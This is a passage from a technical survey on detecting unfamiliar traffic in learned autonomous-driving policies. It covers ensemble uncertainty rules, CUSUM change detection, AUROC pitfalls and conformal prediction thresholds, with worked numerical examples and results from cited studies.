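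The coefficient of variation has its own weakness because it divides by the mean. Estimates with a standard deviation of 1 give a $c_v$ of 0.01 if their mean is 100 but 2 if their mean is 0.5. If the mean is negative, $c_v$ is too, and the rule as written allows the action however much the networks disagree. Suppose one action has a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, and all the others have means near −10 and standard deviations of 8. The rule forbids the first action and picks one of the others, despite their lower means, instead of the fallback.

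In their 2021 work on ensemble quantile networks, Hoel and colleagues replaced the coefficient of variation with the variance, which can still be used when the mean is zero. But the variance depends on the scale of the reward. Multiplying all rewards by ten leaves the best action unchanged but makes the variance 100 times as large, so the threshold has to change too.

### The same method at intersections

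*Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation for Tactical Decision-Making in Intersections* (Hoel, Tram and Sjöberg, 2020) tested the method with many more unfamiliar episodes, but at intersections instead of on a highway. The ego vehicle approached at 10 m/s and had to cross the paths of up to four cars, whose desired speeds in training were 8 to 12 m/s. Three-quarters of these cars drove on regardless of what the ego vehicle did. The policy chose between going first, giving way and following one of the cars.

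Here $c_v$ averaged about 0.04 in familiar traffic, and 99% of its values were below 0.15. The threshold was 0.2, ten times the one for the truck. The rewards were much smaller than the truck's, with 1 point for reaching the goal and −1 for a collision, and $\beta$ was 1 instead of 50. Each task therefore needs its own threshold.

Without the rule, the trained ensemble occasionally collided in the 100 familiar test episodes. In one collision, it braked too late, and its uncertainty had clearly risen beforehand. With the rule, it had no collisions. But zero collisions in 100 episodes is consistent with a true rate of up to about 3%, and the researchers had used test episodes of this kind to choose the threshold.

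These collisions occurred within the training distribution. Hoel and colleagues explain that rare states contribute few training updates, so the trained networks do not fully cancel their random priors in those states. The ensemble can therefore also detect situations that were possible in training but too rare to learn well.

In the tests on unfamiliar traffic, all the other cars had the same desired speed, which was raised in steps from 10 to 20 m/s. At 20 m/s, both the single network and the ensemble predicted that the controlled car would get across before another car that in fact arrived first. The rule prevented most of the collisions, and the share of episodes in which it intervened grew with speed. The fallback could brake at up to 10 m/s², roughly the limit of tyres on a dry road. Braking that hard stops a car in 5 m from 10 m/s, but takes 31 m from 25 m/s, and few drivers following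 closely could react in time.

### Choosing a plan that every model accepts

Besides stopping a policy, an ensemble can help it choose a better plan. In *Can Autonomous Vehicles Identify, Recover From, and Adapt to Distribution Shifts?*, Filos, Tigas and colleagues (2020) developed a method for this called robust imitative planning and tested it on simulated city driving.

Each model in this ensemble learns from recorded driving. Given a scene $x$, model $k$ returns $q(y \mid x;\theta_k)$, the likelihood that the expert would follow the path $y$. The variance of its logarithm across the models measures how much they disagree about a plan:

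$$u(y) = \mathrm{Var}_k\big[\log q(y \mid x;\theta_k)\big]$$

The cautious version of the planner judges each plan by the model that finds it least likely, and picks the plan for which this lowest score is highest:

$$y^* = \arg\max_y \; \min_k \; \big[\log q(y \mid x;\theta_k) + \log p(G \mid y)\big]$$

The second term rewards plans that end near the goal $G$. Another version uses the average score over the models.

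Suppose three models give a lane change log-likelihoods of −1, −1 and −7, and all three give slowing down −4. If both plans serve the goal equally well, the version that averages the scores changes lanes, because the lane change averages −3 and slowing down averages −4. The cautious version uses the lowest score for each plan, −7 for the lane change and −4 for slowing down, so it slows down. The variance across the models is 8 for the lane change and 0 for slowing down.

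Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of tests in CARLA. The planners learned from CARLA's rule-based autopilot in one town and then drove through situations absent from that town, such as hills and roundabouts. The table shows the percentage of trips completed without an accident or traffic violation.

| City-driving planner | Unusual turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
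| Single model | 74.3% | 70.0% | 20.0% | 47.1% |
| Ensemble, most optimistic model | 68.6% | 75.0% | 6.0% | 50.9% |
| Ensemble, average | 84.3% | 97.5% | 38.0% | 64.5% |
| Ensemble, most pessimistic model | 87.1% | 87.5% | 42.0% | 62.7% |

The optimistic version uses the same models as the other two ensembles but chooses the plan with the highest score from any single model. Its 6% on roundabouts shows that an ensemble can hurt performance if the planner follows whichever model is most confident. The cautious and average versions did better than the single model on all four tasks, but the differences on unusual turns are within the reported uncertainty. In the busy town, a different system that received exact positions from the simulator did slightly better, at 65.5%, but it almost always failed on the other three tasks.

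Filos and colleagues define recovery as success in new scenes where planners that ignore uncertainty fail. Their method recovered in some scenes, but even its best version failed on 58% of roundabout trips. To test detection, they collected 50 scenes that ended in a crash for each method and examined the uncertainty four seconds before the crash. They concluded that the variance between models was a useful warning, unlike the likelihood from a single model. A car at 25 m/s covers 100 m in four seconds, which is enough distance to stop if it brakes immediately at 4 m/s², but not if a human driver first needs 1.5 seconds to react.

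The method sometimes detected an unfamiliar scene but still failed to choose a safe path. For these cases, the researchers added a version that asks an expert for the right path when the variance is high and learns from the answer, much as in DAgger. Success rose with the number of these demonstrations. The researchers set the alarm threshold to keep missed dangers at a chosen level, which does not limit false alarms.

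### When all the networks are wrong together

Disagreement reveals only the errors that the networks do not share. Write network $k$'s estimate as the true value $Q$ plus a shared error $b$ and an individual error $d_k$. If the individual errors are independent, with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, the expected squared error of the average of $K$ networks is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\bar Q - Q)^2\big] = b^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{K}$$

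Adding networks reduces the second term but leaves $b$ unchanged. If the true value of an action is 40 and ten networks all estimate about 90 with a standard deviation of 0.5, $c_v$ is less than 0.006, well below the truck's threshold, even though the estimate is about 50 too high.

Training in the same simulator can cause such a shared error. In the earlier lane-change example, the policy receives the same input whether the follower keeps a time gap of 1 s or 0.5 s. If every follower in training kept a 1 s gap, all ten networks learn to predict that driver's braking, and they give the same estimates, with the same spread, for a follower that keeps 0.5 s. No ensemble with these inputs can detect the difference until the follower fails to brake.

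The networks also cannot disagree about something that is missing from their input. The truck policy receives a list of vehicles, so a ladder on the road changes none of its estimates. Training each network on a different sample does not solve this problem or correct a systematic measurement error in a recording, since every sample contains that error.

Some newer ensembles share part of the network among their members to save computing time. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses an ensemble whose members are separate output sections on top of one shared encoder, which condenses the observation. If such an encoder discards the detail that makes a scene unusual, every member receives the same familiar-looking summary.

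### Which uncertainty affects the decision

A spread in predictions can come from chance in the traffic instead of missing experience. Suppose a merge will earn either 10 or −10 points. If all ten networks predict an even chance of each, the variance of the outcome is 100 even though the networks agree. If five are certain of 10 and five are certain of −10, the total variance is again 100, but all of it comes from disagreement. Hoel and colleagues therefore had each network estimate a whole distribution of returns, and they set separate thresholds for the two kinds of variance.

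Networks can predict the same average return but disagree about the risk of a rare crash. If one network predicts a return of 10 for certain and another predicts a 5% chance of −20 and a 95% chance of about 11.6, both averages are 10. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares the networks' averages over only their worst outcomes. For the worst 5%, these are 10 and −20. The paper's policy drives through simulated intersections without traffic lights. It tightens its safety constraints as its uncertainty rises, rather than switching to a fallback at a fixed threshold.

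A different approach generates many plans from a single network. *Using Ensemble Diffusion to Estimate Uncertainty for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Wintel, Høeg and colleagues, 2025) sampled 128 paths at a time from one diffusion model in simulated city driving and made the car brake whenever the planned speeds varied too much. In one set of tests, collisions with vehicles fell from 0.37 to 0.32 per kilometre, and the overall driving score rose from 76.4 to 78.1. In another set with denser traffic, these collisions fell from 1.10 to 1.02 per kilometre, but the score dropped from 62.6 to 61.9 because the car ran out of time more often. Both changes in score are smaller than the variation between runs.

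Of the 100 moments with the greatest spread, 83 involved other road users, such as cars at a junction, and 17 had no visible cause. Wintel and colleagues point out that the spread reflects both chance and a lack of experience, and that the system failed to predict some dangerous situations. Samples from one model also share all its weights, so they can be similar in an unfamiliar scene where separately trained networks would differ.

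An uncertainty measure that detects more failures can still lead to worse driving. *Centaur* (2025), another study of city driving, compared several measures, and the best one identified 62.8% of failures. When high uncertainty triggered a cautious fallback path, this measure triggered the fallback most often and produced a lower driving score than a less sensitive one.

Uncertainty about what the sensors have detected may also be the wrong thing to measure. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined staged encounters in which another vehicle threatened a learned driving system called DiffusionDrive. The system had already detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of the collisions, so an alarm for missed objects would have warned of very few. The study counted detections at distances of 5 to 35 m. A car at 25 m/s covers 35 m in 1.4 seconds,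 so the share could be different at highway speeds.

*Not All Uncertainty Matters* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a car should resolve an uncertainty only if the answer could improve its plan. The system simulates several plausible versions of the scene and estimates how much knowing the correct one would reduce the plan's penalty. Suppose an object ahead has a 10% chance of being a stationary car and is otherwise a plastic bag. Braking carries a penalty of 5 points in either case, while keeping speed carries no penalty if the object is a bag and 100 points if it is a car. Without more information, braking is better, with a penalty of 5 against an expected 10. Knowing what the object is would reduce the expected penalty to 0.5, so the information is worth 4.5 points. If the object is on the hard shoulder and keeping speed is safe either way, the information is worth nothing,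 however uncertain the object's identity is.

In CARLA, this approach halved unnecessary requests to a larger cloud model compared with requests at fixed intervals, and raised the rate of successful trips by more than 6%. The approach depends on the simulated versions including the real one.

The truck's networks can also disagree about an action's value while agreeing on what to do. Their estimates for braking gently might range from 40 to 60, even though each network rates it ten points above every other action. The rule based on $c_v$ would still forbid braking gently and use the fallback. Counting how many networks prefer each action would avoid that intervention, but it would miss a danger when all ten networks prefer the same wrong action.

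## Scoring unfamiliar observations and counting false alarms

A car can use a separate detector to recognize unfamiliar traffic, instead of comparing several policies. The detector can compute a score from the current observation or from a few seconds of observations. The score should be higher the less the traffic resembles the training data, and the car treats the situation as unfamiliar if the score passes a threshold. Developers can add such a detector after training without changing the policy.

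### Four ways to score an observation

A distance score measures how far an observation is from the training data. It often uses features, the numbers that an inner layer of a network computes from the observation. If the training data have mean features $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$, a common distance for a new observation with features $z$ is

$$D(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (z-\mu)}$$

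Suppose there are two features, a car's speed and its gap, each measured in standard deviations from its average, and that their correlation in training is 0.8. A car that is 1.5 above average on both has a Mahalanobis distance of 1.6. If its speed is 1.5 above average and its gap is 1.5 below, the distance is 4.7. Checking each feature's range separately would pass both cars.

A density model estimates how likely an observation is under the training distribution, and the score is the negative logarithm of that likelihood. Suppose half the training data come from jams at about 5 m/s and half from free-flowing traffic at about 30 m/s, each with a standard deviation of 2 m/s. Traffic at 17.5 m/s is at zero distance from the overall mean, but its density is close to zero because it is more than six standard deviations from the mean of each group. *Benchmarking Vision Foundation Models for Input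 Monitoring in Autonomous Driving* (2025) models the density of image features from city scenes in this way. Filtering out unfamiliar images improved the results of a second network that labels the parts of each image.

Reconstruction error comes from an autoencoder, a network that compresses an observation into a few numbers and rebuilds it from them. The autoencoder trains only on familiar data, so it should rebuild unfamiliar observations less accurately. The detector in *Assurance Monitoring in Learning Enabled Cyber Physical Systems* rebuilds each input several times and checks what fraction of familiar examples have errors at least as large. De Vita, Wiederer and Belagiannis (2026), in *Forecasting the Past*, note that reconstruction methods struggle to distinguish complex inputs from unfamiliar ones. For example, the track of a stationary car is one position repeated, so an autoencoder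 may rebuild it accurately even if no car stopped in training.

A prediction-error score uses a model that predicts the next traffic state from recent ones. The score is the distance between the predicted and observed positions.

The scores differ in which of the four sources of shift they can detect. The table's entries are based on how each score works rather than on a single experiment comparing them.

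| Score | Policy's own errors | Other drivers' reactions | Vehicle and sensors | Rare events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature distance or density, one frame | Yes, once the car is in an unusual position | Only after positions or speeds become unusual | Odd readings, but not weaker brakes | Yes, if the features include what is unusual |
| Reconstruction error, one frame | Yes, once the car is in an unusual position | Only after positions or speeds become unusual | Odd readings, but not weaker brakes | Yes, unless the scene is easy to rebuild |
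| Prediction error | Poorly, because a slow drift is easy to predict | Yes, after the driver has reacted | Yes, if the model also predicts the ego vehicle's motion | Only if something moves unexpectedly |

### Drivers who look normal but react differently

A detector that uses a single frame cannot distinguish the two followers in the earlier lane-change example, one of whom brakes at about 1.8 m/s² while the other hardly brakes.

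Suppose a prediction model has learned only from drivers who keep a 1 s gap. Its position error for the closer follower is about 0.2 m after half a second, 0.9 m after one second and 3.6 m after two. If measured positions are off by about 0.5 m, the detector has little evidence in the first second, and the ego vehicle is already in the lane by the end of it.

The detector can give an earlier warning by tracking how drivers follow one another. If most of them keep shorter gaps than the model predicts, many small errors build up before the ego vehicle changes lanes.

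Simple descriptions of the scene may not reveal changes in prediction error. *Adaptive Multi-Modal Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (Guo and Su, 2025) gives an example in which errors switch between a low and a high level while the number of vehicles, their speeds and the map view hardly change.

### Adding up weak evidence

CUSUM (short for cumulative sum) is a test that adds up such small errors. Let $f$ be the distribution of prediction errors in familiar traffic and $g$ their distribution after a change. For each new error $e_t$, the test updates a running total:

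$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(e_t)}{f(e_t)}\right), \qquad W_0 = 0$$

The detector raises an alarm when the running total $W_t$ reaches a threshold $b$. Errors that are more likely after a change than before it increase the total, and other errors reduce it. Since the total never falls below zero, a long period of ordinary driving does not delay a later alarm.

For example, suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.5 m, and their mean rises from 0.5 m to 1 m. The log-likelihood ratio is then $2e_t - 1.5$. In this run, the change happens just before check 4 and the threshold is 4.

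| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error (m) | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Added to the total | −0.3 | 0.3 | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.1 | −0.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |
| $W_t$ | 0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 4.0 |

The alarm comes on the sixth check after the change. No single error is more than two standard deviations above the familiar mean, so testing each error separately against that limit would have missed the change.

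A higher threshold reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay. Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) state the standard result for this tradeoff in *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*. With a threshold of $b$, the average time between false alarms is at least $e^b$ checks, and for large $b$ the worst-case average delay is about $b / D_{\mathrm{KL}}(g\,\|\,f)$ checks.

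In the example, the divergence is 0.5, and a threshold of $b = 4$ guarantees an average of only 55 checks between false alarms, or 5.5 seconds at ten checks a second. To guarantee an average of an hour, $b$ has to be about 10.5, and the delay is then about 2.1 seconds, or 52 m at 25 m/s. For an average of 1,000 hours, $b$ is 17.4 and the delay is 3.5 seconds, or 87 m. Reducing false alarms a thousandfold adds only 1.4 seconds to the delay, though that could be enough to prevent the car from stopping in time. The calculation assumes independent errors, but errors a tenth of a second apart tend to be similar, so false alarms would probably be more frequent.

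In practice, nobody knows $g$ in advance. Guo and colleagues suggest using the familiar distribution moved up by an assumed amount $\kappa$. If the errors are normal and really rise by $\eta$, each check adds on average

$$\frac{\kappa}{\sigma^2}\left(\eta - \frac{\kappa}{2}\right)$$

to the total before the floor at zero. This is positive only if $\kappa$ is less than twice $\eta$, so it is safer to assume a small change than a large one. The researchers' own test agrees: with a real shift of 2.5, an assumed shift of 1 worked, while 5 and 10 failed.

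Guo and colleagues measured detection delays on city recordings from Beijing, holding the false-alarm rate equal across methods. CUSUM took three steps when given both distributions and up to eight when given only their means and variances. A test that compared each error with a moving average took 15 steps, and a chi-square test took 50. However, each error was an average over a six-step forecast, so a car can calculate it only after those six steps have passed, and the three-step delay seems to leave out this wait.

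Familiar traffic can also produce large prediction errors, for example when cars merge. Guo and Su (2025) therefore use separate error distributions and thresholds for easy and difficult traffic. In simulations that switched between the two, this cut the average delay from 18.7 steps to 11.2. The average time between false alarms was about 2,200 steps, or less than four minutes at ten steps a second.

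### What AUROC measures

Researchers often summarize a detector's performance by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots the share of unfamiliar cases the detector finds against the share of familiar cases it wrongly flags, at every threshold. The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar case scores higher than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%.

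*Latent Dynamics-Aware OOD Monitoring for Trajectory Prediction with Provable Guarantees* (Guo and Su, 2026) compared detectors on NGSIM highway recordings, giving each the same sequence of prediction errors. The new method in the last row compares pairs of successive errors with pairs from familiar driving, so it can also detect a change in how errors follow one another.

| Detector | AUROC | Familiar cases wrongly flagged when it finds 95% of unfamiliar ones |
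|---|---|---|
| One error at a time (two methods) | 71% and 74% | 62% and 57% |
| Basic CUSUM | 82% | 44% |
| CUSUM with mixed error distributions | 85% | 41% |
| CUSUM with separate easy and difficult traffic | 88% | 36% |
| Pairs of successive errors | 93% | 24% |

Adding up evidence over time clearly helped. But the unfamiliar traffic consisted of recorded trajectories that the researchers had altered by at most 1 m per point, following a method developed to make trajectory predictions fail. The alterations averaged less than half a metre but more than doubled the prediction error. The test therefore favours detectors based on prediction error, and it does not show how well these detectors would recognize drivers with different habits.

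### From a percentage to false alarms per hour

A detector that runs ten times a second makes 36,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags 0.1% of familiar observations, it produces 36 false alarms an hour. If an unfamiliar situation occurs once in ten hours and the detector catches 95% of such situations, there are about 380 false alarms for every correct one. False alarms often come in runs because successive observations are similar, but even if they came in runs of ten and each run counted as one alarm, there would be about 38 false alarms for every correct one.

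AUROC does not reveal this problem because it doesn't depend on how common unfamiliar situations are. It also averages over all thresholds, including many that are unusable in a car. If the scores of familiar and unfamiliar cases follow normal distributions with equal spread, a detector with an AUROC of 93% finds only about 16% of unfamiliar cases at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. At the same rate, a detector with an AUROC of 99.9% finds about 90%, but if the developer allows only one false alarm in ten hours, it finds about 43%.

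Guo and Su's 2025 detector shows the same gap in measured results. With one of two prediction models, it had an AUROC of 93% but an area under the precision-recall curve of only 0.11. Precision is the share of alarms that are real, so about one alarm in nine was correct, on average over the possible detection rates.

### Predicting crashes in highway-env

De Vita and colleagues trained separate policies for merging, an intersection and a roundabout in highway-env, then tested whether a detector could distinguish each policy's crashes from its safe episodes on the same task. They report AUROC values of 99.9% for merging, 96.1% for the intersection and 95.8% for the roundabout. Because each policy was tested on the task it was trained for, these figures do not measure a shift from highway driving to other roads.

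The detector uses a variant of prediction error. A car cannot yet compare a forecast of the future with what happens, so the method splits the recent past in half and predicts the second half from the first. Its score is not the prediction loss $\mathcal{L}$ itself but the size of the loss's gradient:

$$S = \big\lVert \nabla_h \mathcal{L} \big\rVert_2$$

Here $h$ stands for the numbers that enter the last layer of the prediction network. A high score means a small change in $h$ would change the loss a lot, which De Vita and colleagues expect for inputs the network fits poorly. Computing the score takes about 3 ms.

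For each task, the detector trained on 10,000 episodes without a collision. The test used 1,000 safe episodes and 1,000 that ended in a collision. In the collision episodes, the detector scored the observation one second before impact. The researchers compared their method with two autoencoders, one of which rebuilds hidden parts of the trajectory, and with an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate an observation from the rest.

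| AUROC for crashes | Merge | Intersection | Roundabout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 99.9% | 64.3% | 85.1% |
| Masked autoencoder | 99.9% | 65.5% | 85.8% |
| Isolation forest | 99.1% | 67.9% | 91.1% |
| Gradient score | 99.9% | 96.1% | 95.8% |

The new method was no better than an ordinary autoencoder at merging, the task closest to highway driving, and its advantage was large only at the intersection. The baselines did not include a simple check of distance and closing speed, which might also recognize many crashes one second ahead. Half the test episodes were crashes, so the result does not show what fraction of alarms would be correct in normal driving. A one-second warning is also too short at highway speed. If a car at 25 m/s starts braking at 4 m/s² when it is 25 m from a stationary vehicle, it still hits the vehicle at about 21 m/s.

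The same study did test real distribution shift, using recordings from cities and weather conditions absent from training. On these recordings, the gradient score had an AUROC of 71.0%, compared with 56.8% for the best earlier method. The prediction loss alone reached 51%, hardly better than guessing, perhaps because drivers in a new city can move as predictably as those in a familiar one.

On another dataset, the researchers removed manoeuvres such as left turns from the training data and then tried to detect them, with AUROC values of 70% to 79%. Many of the unfamiliar manoeuvres had lower gradients than the familiar ones, the opposite of what the method assumes, so an alarm for high scores would miss them. The researchers suspect that training failed to converge after so much data had been removed.

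### Training on situations in which a driver took over

False alarms matter less if the detector runs after a drive instead of during it. *DRARL* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses such a detector to analyse disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from the automated system. The study covers 2,843 disengagements from robotaxis in Beijing and Guangzhou and rebuilds typical cases in CARLA. This example is from city driving because no comparable highway study is available.

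The method first looks for the cause of the disengagement. A prediction model trained on the policy's training history generates 1,000 possible positions for each nearby road user one second ahead. If the probability of the observed position is below 0.01%, the method classifies the behaviour as unfamiliar. It searches the recording for the first such moment before the driver took over. If there is none, it assumes the driver took over for some other reason and leaves the policy unchanged.

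Otherwise, the policy trains on variations of the case. The road user repeats the unexpected behaviour in some episodes and follows a reactive driver model in others, so the policy does not learn to expect the behaviour every time. The researchers trained the policy on less than 5% of the cases of each type and tested it on all of them.

| Training method | Crossing: collisions | Crossing: passed | Cut-in: collisions | Cut-in: passed |
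|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay of the recorded case | 45% | 55% | 42% | 58% |
| Variations from a random starting moment | 12% | 49% | 35% | 50% |
| Variations from the first unfamiliar moment | 0% | 82% | 6% | 81% |

In the crossing cases, a pedestrian or cyclist rushed across the road. In the cut-in cases, another car overtook and squeezed back into the lane. Starting from a random moment reduced collisions but often left the car stuck. Starting from the takeover barely helped, because the cause came earlier. Even the best policy got stuck in 18% of the crossing cases.

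Late human reactions also affect learning on highways. *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (2026) tested a method that accounts for these delays on a four-lane road in highway-env, with human experts who could take control. With this method, 34% of runs ended early, for example because the car left the road, compared with 85% for HG-DAgger. The delay-aware method learns from the interventions but does not detect unfamiliar traffic.

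Zhou and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 179 of 2,400 frames of normal driving, or 7.5%. At that rate, a detector checking ten times a second in a moving car would raise about 2,700 false alarms an hour. If the analysis starts only after a driver has taken over, false alarms lead to some unnecessary training.

### Unfamiliar traffic and dangerous traffic

None of these scores measures danger directly. A convoy of vintage cars in the next lane may be very unfamiliar but need no response. If many drivers in the training data followed at half a second, a gap of 12.5 m at 25 m/s gets a low score. But if the car ahead brakes hard and the ego vehicle starts braking equally hard 0.6 seconds later, the ego vehicle needs 15 m more to stop than the car ahead. That is more than the gap, so it hits the car ahead.

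Traffic can also change measurably without much effect on driving performance. *Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) compared scenes from road tests conducted in the same region during different weeks. A classifier identified the week correctly 53.4% of the time. This was only slightly better than guessing for any one scene, but it was enough to detect a difference between the weeks. The study concludes that such a shift need not change every performance measure by a similar amount.

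One remedy is to predict danger separately, for example by estimating whether the car will come too close to another vehicle in the next few seconds. This can detect a gap that is risky but familiar. However, the estimate depends on a model of how other drivers will behave, and that model may be wrong in unfamiliar traffic, so the estimate does not replace a novelty score.

Another remedy is to ignore unfamiliar behaviour that is too far away to matter. When Zhou and colleagues counted only road users within 20 m, the number of wrongly flagged frames fell from 179 to 7. But a car travelling at 25 m/s covers 20 m in 0.8 seconds and needs 78 m to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so a highway detector would have to include vehicles much further away, and some of the false alarms would return.

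## Setting the alarm threshold and choosing what the car does next

A novelty score affects driving only after someone chooses a threshold and decides what the car does when the score passes it. Hoel and colleagues chose the truck's threshold by looking at the score's values in familiar traffic. Conformal prediction, a more formal method, turns a sample of past errors into a threshold with a known error rate.

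### A threshold from past errors

Suppose a network predicts how far away the nearest car will be in three seconds. A developer runs it on 99 recorded situations not used in its training and measures the error in each. If the 90th smallest error is 6 m, the developer adds a margin of 6 m either side of every new prediction. The true distance will then fall within the margin with a probability of at least 90%.

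In general, with $n$ calibration errors and an allowed miss rate of $\alpha$, the margin $\hat q$ is the error with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. For a new situation $x$ with prediction $f(x)$ and true outcome $y$,

$$P\big(|y - f(x)| \le \hat q\,\big) \ge 1-\alpha$$

This works for any network, though a poor one will have a wide margin. It requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 errors (99 old and one new) is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest.

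The same procedure can set a threshold for a novelty score, with $\alpha$ as the false-alarm rate in familiar traffic. A low rate requires many calibration scores. At ten checks per second, one false alarm in ten hours means an $\alpha$ of 1 in 360,000, which requires at least 359,999 scores. With fewer, the required rank is higher than the number of scores. The method cannot estimate how many unfamiliar situations the detector will miss, because the calibration data contain none.

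The 90% rate is an average over all situations. If the margin is right 95% of the time in jams and 45% of the time in merges, the overall rate is still 90% when jams make up 90% of driving and merges the other 10%.

### Why driving data are not exchangeable

Driving data are not exchangeable because successive errors tend to be similar, traffic changes with the time of day and the road, and the policy's actions affect which situations come next.

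When the traffic changes, a fixed margin can lose its guarantee without warning. If the calibration errors are spread evenly between 0 and 10 m, the 90% margin is about 9 m. If the errors in new traffic are spread evenly between 0 and 20 m, the same margin covers only 45% of them.

### Adjusting the margin while driving

Online conformal prediction changes the margin after each outcome. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, lower the allowed miss rate after too many misses, which widens the margin, and raise it again after too few. Huang, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts*, use a later version that changes the margin itself:

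$$q_{t+1} = q_t + \eta\,(\mathrm{err}_t - \alpha)$$

Here $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the prediction error at check $t$ was larger than $q_t$ (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\eta = 0.1$, a miss raises the margin $q$ by 0.09 and a correct prediction lowers it by 0.01, so the margin stays level when one prediction in ten misses.

Huang and colleagues prove a limit on the miss rate that needs no assumption about the traffic except that no error exceeds some largest value $B$. If $q$ rises above $B$, a miss is impossible and $q$ falls. If $q$ drops below zero, every prediction misses and $q$ rises. So $q$ stays within a range of width $B + \eta$. Over $W$ checks, its total change is $\eta$ times the number of misses beyond $\alpha W$, which gives

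$$\frac{1}{W}\sum_t \mathrm{err}_t \;\le\; \alpha + \frac{B+\eta}{\eta W}$$

For errors between 0 and 1 and a step size of 0.1, the last term is $11/W$. The miss rate is at most 11% over 1,100 checks and at most 37.5% over 40. Over 12 or fewer checks, the limit is above 100% and therefore uninformative. A larger step tightens the limit but makes the margin jump between very wide and very narrow. *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage* (2026) studies how much this kind of long-run requirement adds to the cumulative prediction error.

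### What a long-run rate leaves open

The theorem limits how often predictions miss over a long period. It does not limit the chance of a miss at a given moment, and a miss is not the same as a collision. A car that checks ten times a second could be right for nine seconds of ordinary driving and wrong for the whole second in which another car cuts in, for a miss rate of 10%.

Coverage over short periods is harder to guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives a bound, but only by also assuming that the probability of a correct prediction changes smoothly with the chosen level. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) finds that most online methods still adapt slowly, and proposes one meant to restore the target rate soon after a shift.

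The margin also adjusts late because the car has to wait for each outcome. Suppose the margin is 0.2, the errors jump to 0.6, and each forecast is for three steps ahead. It takes five misses to raise the margin above 0.6, and the fifth outcome arrives seven steps after the first bad forecast. At ten steps per second, that delay is 0.7 seconds, in which a car moving at 25 m/s travels 17.5 m. At one step per second, the car travels 175 m.

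### Switching between a fast and a cautious policy

Huang and colleagues tested the online margin in highway-env, on a four-lane road with 50 other cars. The ego vehicle can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or keep its speed. It receives the relative positions and speeds of the five nearest vehicles ahead. A run ends after a collision or 40 seconds.

Two policies were trained with a deep Q-network for 200,000 steps each. The cautious policy loses a point for a collision and has no other reward, while the fast policy also earns up to half a point for speed. Neither can stop, because the ego vehicle's minimum speed is 20 m/s.

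A separate network uses the last five observations to predict the distance $l$ to the nearest vehicle three steps ahead, converted to a closeness between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde l = \frac{2}{1+e^{0.1\,l}}$$

The network learned from 30,000 runs at speeds between 20 and 30 m/s. The cautious policy drives whenever the predicted closeness plus the margin reaches a threshold, and the fast policy drives otherwise. With a threshold of 0.5, for example, a predicted distance of 20 m gives a closeness of 0.24. If recent forecasts have been good and the margin is 0.1, the sum is 0.34 and the fast policy stays in control. If the margin has grown to 0.3, the sum is 0.54 and the cautious policy takes over, although the prediction is the same.

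After training, the researchers raised the ego vehicle's maximum speed from 30 to 40 and then 50 m/s. They also tested policies that received the prediction and the margin as inputs and learned to use them through reinforcement learning. The table shows the mean run length and mean speed over 500 runs.

| Policy | 20–30 m/s (as in training) | 20–40 m/s | 20–50 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast policy alone | 33.6 s, 29.0 m/s | 19.4 s, 35.1 m/s | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s |
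| Switch between fast and cautious | 38.7 s, 24.2 m/s | 37.8 s, 23.9 m/s | 34.9 s, 25.3 m/s |
| Learned, prediction only | 32.7 s, 29.3 m/s | 19.4 s, 34.5 m/s | 20.3 s, 34.1 m/s |
| Learned, prediction and margin | 32.2 s, 29.4 m/s | 25.0 s, 32.1 m/s | 20.1 s, 34.0 m/s |
| Same, with a penalty for a large margin | 33.2 s, 29.3 m/s | 13.1 s, 36.0 m/s | 13.3 s, 36.0 m/s |
| Same, with a penalty for margin times closeness | 34.4 s, 29.4 m/s | 16.5 s, 35.6 m/s | 16.7 s, 36.3 m/s |
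| Same, with both penalties | 33.5 s, 28.8 m/s | 18.0 s, 33.8 m/s | 19.5 s, 34.2 m/s |

The switch did far better than the fast policy at unfamiliar speeds, but it did not make driving safe. A collision shortens a run by at most 40 seconds, so the switch's mean run length of 34.9 seconds implies that at least 13% of its runs ended in a collision. The same calculation gives at least 67% for the fast policy.

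Much of the improvement probably comes from driving slowly. Even at the speeds used in training, the switching policy lasted five seconds longer than the fast one and drove almost 5 m/s slower. The unfamiliar element in this test was the ego vehicle's own speed, and the other drivers kept the same rules throughout. A fixed limit of 30 m/s would have removed that element without a detector.

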